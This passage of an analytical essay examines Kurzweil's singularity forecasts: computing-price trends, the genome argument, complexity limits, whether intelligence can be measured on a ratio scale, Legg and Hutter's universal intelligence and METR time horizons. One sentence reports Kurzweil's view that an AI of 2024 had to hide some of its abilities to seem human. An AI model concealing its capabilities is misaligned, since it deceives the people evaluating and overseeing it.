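If the doubling time stays between two and three years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ cps between about 2035 and 2042, but it will not buy 10²⁶ cps until the twenty-second century.

### Choosing the data

Kurzweil applies his law to technological progress in general, where the evidence is weaker. He says the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The historian Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that this reasoning quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil's arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years adds up to nearly 15,000 years of progress over a century. But there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress", so no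 observation could show that the rate had doubled.

As evidence, Kurzweil plots important events in biological and human history, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. To answer the charge that he had picked convenient events, he combined fifteen lists from different sources and used a set of 28 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled from such lists.

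People remember recent events in more detail, so a typical list has early entries billions of years apart and recent entries decades apart. Using many lists does not remove this bias if all their authors share it. The chart also cannot show a gap of more than fifty years after an event that happened fifty years ago, because the next event on the list has already happened. A historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar line leading to 1900.

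Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his milestones. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* reports that he fitted an S-shaped curve to them and estimated that it reached its apex around 1990. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agrees that nobody can extend the line on this chart into the future. His predicted dates come from the price of computing, which has a unit of measurement, so they do not depend on the chart.

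The computing chart is also selective, showing famous machines and leaving out thousands of worse ones. This is reasonable if the chart is meant to show what the best machine per dollar can do. But a good fit to the twentieth century is weak support for the formula, because Kurzweil chose its three constants to match those same machines.

### S-curves and new paradigms

Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every real process of exponential growth is the early part of a logistic curve, or S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply exponentially until food runs short. Early on, the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart. At 1% of its ceiling, an S-curve is 1% below the matching exponential, and halfway up it is 50% below.

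Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was approaching the "knee of the curve", where growth starts to look explosive. Modis calculates that such a knee must lie below about 13% of the ceiling at which growth levels off, and concludes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that only about one more order of magnitude of growth remains.

For computing, this conclusion was wrong. Kurzweil's $2,000 personal computer of 2004 executed about two billion instructions per second, or one billion per $1,000. The Google machine of 2023 delivers over 100,000 times as many calculations per dollar, although the calculations are simpler. The mistake was to treat the knee as a property of the curve. An exponential has the same shape everywhere, and its apparent knee moves when the chart's vertical scale changes. In his *Response*, Kurzweil more sensibly defines the knee by when growth becomes large enough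 to affect most people. Growth from 10,000 to 80,000 computers on an early network looked the same on a logarithmic chart as later growth from 10 million to 80 million, but only the later growth changed most people's lives.

The more general objection, that growth eventually reaches a limit, is harder to dismiss, and Kurzweil accepts it for individual technologies. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argues that computing as a whole keeps improving because a new paradigm takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, as had happened four times by 2001. He expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and thought that computing would not approach the limits of physics in this century.

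Later developments support part of this reply. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's update of Kurzweil's chart, describes how the lead passed from general-purpose processors to graphics chips and then to chips designed for neural networks, with progress continuing after the older approach fell behind. However, these are all integrated circuits, and the gains came partly from doing simpler calculations on more specialized hardware, which can only be taken so far. Four successful transitions are also a short record, and nothing in Kurzweil's theory ensures that the next paradigm will be ready when the current one slows down.

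### From calculations to intelligence

Even if hardware had followed the curve exactly, a machine with 10¹⁶ cps would still need the right program to be intelligent. In 2001 Kurzweil himself called the brain's hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He repeated the point in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), adding that the software of intelligence was more important.

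Kurzweil prefers to get the software by copying the brain's methods, which he thinks is feasible because the brain's design is compact. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He is again extrapolating from an exponential trend, but a sharper image of the brain does not by itself explain how the brain works, just as a sharper photograph of a computer chip does not show what program is running on it.

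Kurzweil says that once a computer reaches human-level intelligence, it will "necessarily soar past it". A computer can copy what it has learned to other computers in seconds, whereas a person who learns French cannot transfer the skill to someone else. Computers also remember billions of facts accurately, and their circuits switch more than a million times faster than neurons. These advantages mostly just make a mind faster and better informed, which is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Kurzweil also expects machines to improve their own designs in ever shorter cycles. This is Good's feedback argument, and Kurzweil, like Good, does not show that the improvements will stay large.

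When Kurzweil sets the date of 2045, he stops distinguishing between hardware and intelligence. He expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so one year's spending would buy 10³⁵ cps, a billion times his figure for all human brains. He describes this as nonbiological *intelligence* a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The calculation leaves out software and assumes that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power, though a billion clerks can do a billion times as much arithmetic as one without being a billion times more intelligent.

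Kurzweil reasoned that the computing power the world adds each year would match that of all human brains in the early 2030s, but he set the Singularity at 2045 because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not be profound by then. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he arrived at 2045 largely by extrapolating hardware progress and guessing how much computation would disrupt society. The extrapolation is inconsistent with his own formula, which gives 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps per $1,000 for 2045, about a fortieth of the figure he used. If computing power per dollar doubles every two to three years from 2023, a trillion dollars in 2045 would buy between 0.2 and 3 times his estimate for all human brains.

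Kurzweil's account of how machines reach the human level includes a forecast about software, so it is unfair to criticize that part for equating superintelligence with computing power. The criticism is largely fair above the human level, because there he measures the growth of intelligence in calculations per second.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has kept both of his best-known dates. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of his 2024 book, reports that he now thinks the prediction was too cautious. He argued that an artificial intelligence of 2024 already had to hide some of its abilities to seem human.

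Kurzweil now writes that by 2045 "we will extend our minds many millions-fold". His billionfold figure from 2005 compared one year's new machines with the whole human race, so the new figure is not simply a reduction. The new book still emphasizes the price of computing, but *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the book makes no numerical forecasts for that price. In a 2024 interview, reposted as *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With A.I* (2024), Kurzweil said that people cannot anticipate what something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do. In 2005 he had been more confident that people could say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

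The 2029 forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Computers converse fluently in 2026, although $1,000 in 2023 bought only about a hundredth of the computing power that Kurzweil thought a brain needed. Companies did not need a brain-sized computer to cost $1,000, because they run their models in data centers that cost far more. They also trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text instead of copying the brain's software from scans. Kurzweil had mentioned the training approach in 2001 but considered it less compelling.

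## Is the program of intelligence simple enough to be found and run?

Kurzweil's computer with the brain's capacity needs a program, and he argued that people can find one because the brain's design can be described briefly. His argument concerns algorithmic complexity, or the length of the program. Computational complexity concerns how long the program takes to run, and faster hardware may not overcome this problem. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject the assumption behind both questions, that some program could produce intelligence, arguing that nobody can model a mind.

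### The genome argument

The human genome contains about three billion base pairs, the rungs of the DNA ladder. Each pair has one of four forms, so recording it takes two bits. The whole genome takes about six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive. One sequence, called ALU, appears hundreds of thousands of times, and a computer could store it once with a list of its locations.

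Kurzweil's estimates of the genome's compressed size vary. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* he gives 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. His 2005 book and a letter to the magazine Commentary both give 30 to 100 million. In 2010 he used 50 million, assigned half to the brain, and converted those 25 million bytes into about a million lines of code.

Kurzweil estimates that an adult brain holds about 10¹⁸ bits of information, roughly a billion times as much as the compressed genome. He explains the difference by saying that the genome contains procedures instead of a wiring diagram. Under these procedures, connections start out random and then organize themselves, and the same patterns repeat many times. In the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, a module with four types of neurons repeats about ten billion times, but the genome needs to describe it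 only once. Kurzweil concludes that engineers have to recover only these procedures, which he considers manageable.

The compressed figures are doubtful. Kurzweil calls the compression lossless, meaning that a computer could restore the original exactly. But the copies of a repeated sequence have collected different mutations, and recording the differences takes space. This problem does not defeat his argument, because even the uncompressed genome is more than a hundred million times smaller than his estimate for the adult brain.

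### What the genome leaves out

The biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, objected that the genome is the data and that the program is development, in which cells interact with one another and with their environment to build a brain. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's arithmetic would reduce to about 12 bytes of code. RHEB activates one group of proteins in the cell and inhibits another. Biologists learned this by experiment, because they could not calculate it from the protein's sequence.

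Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome. He used the genome only to estimate how much information the brain's design contains, and he expected engineers to work from scans and models of actual brains. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that measuring the information that starts a process doesn't put an upper bound on the complexity of the process. For example, you can't work out how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel processor by counting its transistors, and a perfect emulation of the processor wouldn't include the games.

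Myers is right that the genome does not contain what an adult mind has learned from experience, just as a chip's design does not contain the software that runs on it. Kurzweil had already accepted this, since he attributes the billionfold increase in information to the brain's interaction with the world. The analogy does not show that the innate design is longer than Kurzweil thought, because a chip's design is complete before anyone installs software.

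Some comments on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* restate the genome argument more carefully. They treat DNA as a program, the human body as the language it is written in, and a person's life as its input. Translating a program into another language adds at most the length of a translator, which is fixed. The translator would have to simulate a fertilized egg and its chemistry. Kurzweil says the cell's machinery does not change the order of magnitude of his estimate. This is plausible because every cell obeys the same physical laws, but nobody has written the translator, so its length is a guess.

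Such a program would also be far too slow to be practical, because it would have to simulate the molecules of a growing embryo and then of a child through years of development. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is for reproducing what a finished brain does, not for growing one.

The genome argument therefore gives a reasonable rough limit on the length of the innate design, but it does not support Kurzweil's inference that people can find or understand something this short. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million bits, and the number of possible programs of that length has about 60 million digits. Even a short program that we already have can be hard to understand. For example, a program might start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. A child can follow these instructions, but mathematicians failed for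 decades to determine whether every starting number eventually leads to 1.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves gave a different reason for doubting Kurzweil's timetable in a 2011 magazine article. They argued that scientific understanding slows as it deepens, because each advance reveals more detail and requires more specialized knowledge. They called this the *complexity brake*. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that closer study of the brain reveals more variation among its neurons, which makes its structure harder to understand.

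The brake would delay superintelligence only if people need to understand the brain to build it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* identifies three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves's article: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long. They expected even the last to depend on a scientific understanding of human cognition. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces this premise. AI Impacts considers the argument poorly supported.

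Kurzweil answered that the complexity brake argument confuses the whole with its parts. To model a pancreas, he argued, you need to understand how one insulin-producing cell works and then apply that understanding to many such cells, without simulating every part of every cell. He also argued that the brain's circuits cannot each have a unique design, because the genome is too small to specify so many designs.

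Kurzweil's pancreas example works because biologists know that the cells release insulin in response to sugar in the blood. Nobody can describe the task of most of the brain's outer layer that precisely. His second point is correct, but the differences between neurons still matter. Chance and experience can create differences that the genome never specified, and Myers argues that a working brain needs them. An engineer who copied one standard neuron billions of times would lose whatever the brain had stored in the connections of individual neurons.

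Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that understanding is unnecessary because scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's example of a bird, which appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, counters this argument. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate flight, because you also need to know how the parts work together. Research on a tiny worm with 302 neurons supports them. Researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986, but for decades afterward nobody could reliably predict the worm's behavior from it.

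### Short programs and large networks

Developers built capable AI systems without copying the brain or waiting for the theory of human cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. The programs that train their neural networks are fairly short, and the systems improved largely through more data, larger networks and more computing power, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it did not stop developers from building systems they only partly understood.

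GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how short the program can be. Its smallest version has 124 million *weights*, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. At four bytes each, they fill about 500 million bytes. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy later published llm.c, which includes a program of about 1,000 lines that trains a network of this design without large software libraries. If a line averages 50 characters, the program is about 50,000 bytes.

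| | Starting design | After learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 50,000 bytes of program | 500 million bytes of weights | 10,000 |
| Human brain, by Kurzweil's estimates | up to 100 million bytes of genome | about 10¹⁷ bytes | about a billion |

Larger models have a higher ratio of weights to code. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, more than 3,000 times as many as the small GPT-2. Training it requires extra code to divide the work among thousands of chips, but the total amount of code is far less than 3,000 times as large.

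People could reasonably call either the training program or the trained weights "the algorithm of intelligence". Researchers had to invent the training program, but it was simple enough for them to find, and a good programmer can read it in an afternoon. A network with random weights produces gibberish, but once training has set the weights, a computer needs only a short program to run them. What the network learns is too large and tangled for anyone to have written by hand, and nobody can fully explain how the weights produce an answer.

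This supports Kurzweil's belief that a compact design can grow into something much more complex. It also supports Myers's point that the starting design leaves out most of what the system ends up with. GPT-2 learned from about 40 billion bytes of human-written text, nearly a million times the length of the training program. Its success does not show that a short program can produce intelligence without a vast amount of material from beings who are already intelligent.

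Some narrower systems did not need that supply. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its weights fill a large file, but their algorithmic complexity is small, because anyone who ran the same program with the same random choices would get the same weights. Replacing human examples with computation works well in chess because a computer can simulate a game perfectly and determine who won. Medicine and politics have no complete set of rules that a program could use to generate its own experience.

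### Searches that outgrow the hardware

A program that people can find must also finish running. In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would then run away exponentially. Among the reasons he gives in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) is that even exponential improvements cannot overcome computational complexity.

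A foundation deciding which of *n* grant applications to fund within its budget can accept or reject each one, so there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Each additional application doubles that number. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second can check 3.6 trillion in an hour, which is enough for 41 applications (about 2.2 trillion combinations) but not for 42 (about 4.4 trillion). A computer twice as fast could handle only one more application in the same time.

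| Speed of the computer | Applications it can handle in an hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41 |
| 2 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 51 |
| 1 million | 61 |
| 1 billion | 71 |

Under Kurzweil's formula, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows by a factor of about 56 quadrillion between 2000 and 2049. For this foundation, that increase would extend the search from 41 applications to 97.

Walsh's own examples are more severe. He mentions algorithms whose running time grows faster than exponentially, such as checking every route for a delivery driver. Going from 20 towns to 21 multiplies the number of round trips by 20, which requires more than four doublings of speed to offset. He also mentions *undecidable* problems, which no computer can solve in every case, however fast it is. For example, no program can determine for every program whether that program will eventually stop.

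A better algorithm helps the foundation much more than faster hardware. A programmer can split the 41 applications into two groups, list the combinations within each group, sort the lists and then look for the best match between them. The two lists contain about three million combinations, instead of 2.2 trillion. The method needs far more memory, and its running time still grows exponentially, but each doubling of hardware speed now lets the foundation handle about two more applications instead of one.

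### P, NP and good enough answers

Drew McDermott, another computer scientist, makes a related argument from the distinction between P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, you can check whether a given round trip through a hundred towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometers by adding up the distances, but finding such a trip is much harder.

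Every problem in P is also in NP, since anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. If they are right, the hardest problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm for even a superintelligent machine to find. As these problems grow larger, the machine would face the same steep rise in computing time as people do.

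However, this limit also applies to brains if they are bound by the same limits as computers. People became intelligent without solving the hardest problems in NP efficiently, so a machine could presumably become more intelligent than people without doing so either. The classes also describe worst cases and exact solutions, whereas a delivery company can usually accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one. Even exact solutions can sometimes be found. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, using a method that excludes most routes without examining them.

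If a chessboard can be any size, perfect play provably requires exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. Programs still beat every human player, because winning only requires playing better than the opponent.

Training neural networks raises the same issue. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether any weights fit a set of examples perfectly is among the hardest problems in NP, even for a network of three neurons. Developers stop training when the network performs well enough instead of looking for a perfect fit, and they almost never know whether better weights exist.

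Walsh accepts that much of artificial intelligence relies on such approximate methods, but he replies that approximation also has limits. For some problems it does. If fares between towns can be any amount, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a round trip through every town for even a hundred times the lowest price, unless P equals NP. But such a guarantee would have to cover every possible set of fares, however strange, and a traveler with an ordinary set may still find a cheap trip easily.

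These results weaken Kurzweil's assumption that a billion times more computing power means a billion times more intelligence, though they do not rule out machines surpassing people. They would also weaken Good's argument for an intelligence explosion if designing a better machine resembled the foundation's search, with each small gain taking twice as much work as the last. Nobody has shown that the two are alike in this way, or that approximate methods will always be good enough. To settle the matter mathematically, someone would first have to define the design problem precisely, including what its *n* is.

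## Can intelligence be measured on a scale that allows multiplication?

Kurzweil predicts a billionfold increase in intelligence, and Chalmers describes a series of machines that are each 10% more intelligent than the last. Both claims require a scale on which multiplying intelligence is meaningful, and many numerical scales do not allow multiplication.

### Three kinds of scale

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual names for these scales in 1946. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. For example, geologists rank minerals by which ones can scratch others, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. Diamond is one step above corundum, which is one step above topaz, but in laboratory tests, diamond is about four times as hard as corundum and corundum is only about twice as hard as topaz.

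On an *interval* scale, differences are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, because the zero is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

A *ratio* scale has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful too. A four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram bag, whether they are weighed in kilograms or pounds.

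Suppose that engineers build five machines in a row, and that each is better than the one before at every intellectual task. Three observers give them scores:

| Machine | Observer A | Observer B | Observer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4th | 8 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 5th | 16 | 5 | 1.9375 |

Growth is exponential according to A, steady according to B, and dwindling according to C. All three rank the machines in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer any one of them.

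If A's scores form an interval scale, the gains do double from each machine to the next, which settles part of the dispute. But A could add 100 to every score without changing the gains, and the first machine would then have 101 points and the last 116. A needs a ratio scale to call the last machine sixteen times as intelligent as the first, or to call any machine 10% more intelligent than another.

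Walsh makes this point against the singularity, writing that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on the scale because it becomes linear if you measure intelligence by its logarithm. (B's scores are the base-2 logarithms of A's, plus one.) He calls this a quibble and then assumes that a reasonable scale exists. He needs that assumption because he also argues that a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the last would never double its intelligence. C's scores follow this pattern, which depends on the choice of scale as much as A's does. The objection therefore applies to confident skeptics as well as confident believers.

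Some definitions, including Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and Chalmers's definition of AI+, require only that levels of intelligence can be ranked. But Chalmers defines AI++ by comparing its lead over the most intelligent human with that human's lead over a mouse, and a ranking alone does not give the size of a lead.

### What an IQ score measures

Psychologists have given people intelligence scores for more than a century. The first IQs were ratios of mental age to actual age, multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old scored 200. This method fails for adults, since nobody expects a sixty-year-old to do twice as well as a thirty-year-old.

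A modern IQ score is a rank among people of the same age, converted into a number. The publishers give the test to a large sample, put the results in order, and assign each rank the value it would have on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people gets 115, someone who does better than 98% gets 130, and someone who does better than 99.9% gets about 145.

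The conversion discards information about how much better one person did than another. If the best tenth of the sample had solved ten times as many problems as everyone else, their IQs would be the same as if they had solved one more problem each. The equal steps also come from the curve. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking about a third of the population, and going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. Both steps are 15 points, but no observation shows that they are equal amounts of intelligence. A person with an IQ of 140 is also not twice as intelligent as one with 70, because an IQ of zero is only a very low rank, which about one person in 78 billion would have.

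The ranking also cannot distinguish between levels of intelligence above the human range, where the singularity begins. The highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. A machine that beat everyone would rank first, and so would a machine vastly better than that one.

Walsh adds that publishers reset the average to 100 when they revise a test, which hides any general improvement. Without that adjustment, scores rose slowly over the last century, a trend called the Flynn effect. He takes the slow rise as a sign of how hard it is for people to raise their own intelligence.

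The raw number of correct answers isn't a ratio scale either. Suppose one person solves 10 of 40 puzzles and another solves 20. If the test had included 20 more puzzles that both could solve, they would have scored 30 and 40. The second person's score would no longer be twice the first's, although neither person's ability would have changed.

### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a wider objection in the 1990s. He argued that whether a mental attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychologists had assumed the answer instead of testing it. Stevens had made this easy by defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, so that any consistent way of scoring a test counted as measurement.

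Length passes a much stricter test. You can lay two rods end to end and check that the result is as long as a third rod. Nobody can lay two minds end to end, but in 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out an indirect test for attributes of this kind. Imagine three people and three sets of problems, and suppose that a person's result depends on the person's ability *A* plus the easiness *E* of the set. You observe that person 1 does at least as well on set 2 as person 2 does on set 1, and that person 2 does at least as well on set 3 as person 3 does on set 2:

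*A*₁ + *E*₂ ≥ *A*₂ + *E*₁

*A*₂ + *E*₃ ≥ *A*₃ + *E*₂

Adding the two lines and cancelling what appears on both sides gives

*A*₁ + *E*₃ ≥ *A*₃ + *E*₁.

So person 1 must do at least as well on set 3 as person 3 does on set 1. If person 1 does worse, ability and easiness don't add together in this way. The test uses only the order of the results, but it can still count against the idea that ability is a quantity. Michell complained that psychologists rarely ran such tests before treating their scores as measurements.

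Intelligence may still be a quantity despite his objection. People used thermometers long before they knew what temperature was, and the spacing of the degrees differed slightly between thermometers filled with different liquids. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the theory of heat engines to define a scale that did not depend on any particular liquid. A theory of intelligence might provide a similar scale, but until someone has one, people have to choose how to space the scores.

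### Hutter's chess player

Hutter shows how much the choice of scale can matter. A player could play chess perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game, although no computer could ever finish the search. If this perfect player has an intelligence of *I* = 1, and the best program available at time *t* has intelligence *I* = *t*, then skill rises steadily from 0 to its maximum at *t* = 1, without an explosion.

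Then relabel the same programs with the formula 1/(1 − *I*):

| Time *t* | Skill *I* | Relabelled skill 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The program at time 0.99 makes the same moves whether its score is 0.99 or 100, and both scales rank the programs in the same order. Yet on the relabelled scale, skill grows hyperbolically and has a mathematical singularity at *t* = 1.

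Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program with a skill of *t* + 0.001 is only slightly better than one with a skill of *t*. This intuition is reasonable, but it assumes that equal steps in *I* are equal improvements, which is the point at issue. Someone who cared only about never losing might value the last thousandth more than all the rest.

Chess ratings form a scale whose intervals have meaning. Under the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91%. If Ana is rated 200 points above Boris and Boris 200 above Clara, Ana should score about 91% against Clara, and a series of games could show this to be wrong. But adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all these predictions unchanged. The scale therefore has no true zero, and "twice as good"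 has no definite meaning even in chess.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, made the most ambitious attempt to supply the missing theory. They considered human tests unsuitable for machines, because a handful of programs for number sequences and shape puzzles might earn a respectable IQ and be useless for anything else. They defined intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned this into a formula:

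Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ.

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
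- *K*(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, in bits.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

In one of their example environments, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

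The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48, also gives those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns does better on average where simple patterns are common. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

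A made-up case with only three environments shows how the sum works:

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Υ** | | **0.125** | **0.45** |

A specialist that is perfect in the most complex environment but helpless elsewhere scores lower than an agent that is mediocre everywhere. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that only records which actions have been rewarded.

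Legg and Hutter's formula does not include computing power. Kurzweil once defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, but Legg and Hutter explicitly reject definitions of that kind. They argue that a rat that could learn and reason like a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

### A highest possible score

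Υ gives multiplication a definite meaning, because an agent with twice the score can expect twice the weighted reward. But the scale has a maximum, reached by AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, giving simpler ones more weight. It works out every possible future in each one and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, since *K* is uncomputable, but a computable agent can come as close to its score as you like.

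A score on this scale therefore cannot keep doubling forever. Even AIXI scores less than 1, because some environments give no reward no matter what the agent does. A machine that started at 0.01 could double its score at most six times, to 0.64, because a seventh doubling would take it past 1.

Relabelling could stretch the scale, as it did for chess, so that an agent's new score went to infinity as its original score approached AIXI's. But a relabelling that preserves the order of agents could not place any of them above AIXI, which ranks highest under a given set of weights.

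Hutter leaves open the possibility of an explosion. Humans may be so far below the top of the scale that the climb would look like an explosion to us, although he cannot rule out that we are already near it. A tiny advantage in score might also be decisive, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) argues that when two agents with significantly different scores have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. If that is right, a machine could be dangerous to people without being any particular number of times more intelligent than they are.

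### The choice of reference machine

*K* depends on the programming language, so theorists fix a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that runs the programs. For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes every *K* by at most the length of a program that translates between them.

The translator's length matters a great deal for Υ because *K* is in the exponent. A 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to a million. In the three-environment example, suppose another machine swaps the simplest and most complex environments. The weights become 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.3, so their order reverses.

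Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that the choice of reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be in general. If AIXI, built for one reference machine, begins by pressing a left-hand button, a different reference machine can give 99% of the weight to a world where pressing left first means no reward ever again and pressing anything else first means the maximum reward forever. Under the new weights, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that happens to press right first scores at least 0.99.

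They also proved that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. For doing nothing, the proof uses a machine that gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent acts, then withholds all reward forever.

AIXI may never correct a bad starting assumption, because an agent learns only about the actions it takes. If it believes that leaving its chair means permanent misery, it stays in the chair and never finds out that it was wrong. A system that only predicts does recover, as Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains. Such a system sees the right answer whatever it predicted, so changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of wrong predictions.

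The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. In practice, quite different agents may rank in the same order on every simple machine that anyone would seriously propose. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates scores by testing agents on randomly generated programs, but this requires choosing a language for the programs first. A claim that one agent is exactly twice as intelligent as another would depend on that choice.

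### Human working time as a unit

Another approach is to measure what a system can do in units that already form a ratio scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time people take to complete tasks. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

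METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve is logistic and uses the logarithm of human time, which amounts to

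*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*h*)^*b*),

where *T* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls. When *T* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For example, if *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed at 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons for leading models. The last column shows the number of doublings from one minute to each horizon.

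| Model | Released | Horizon | Doublings from one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
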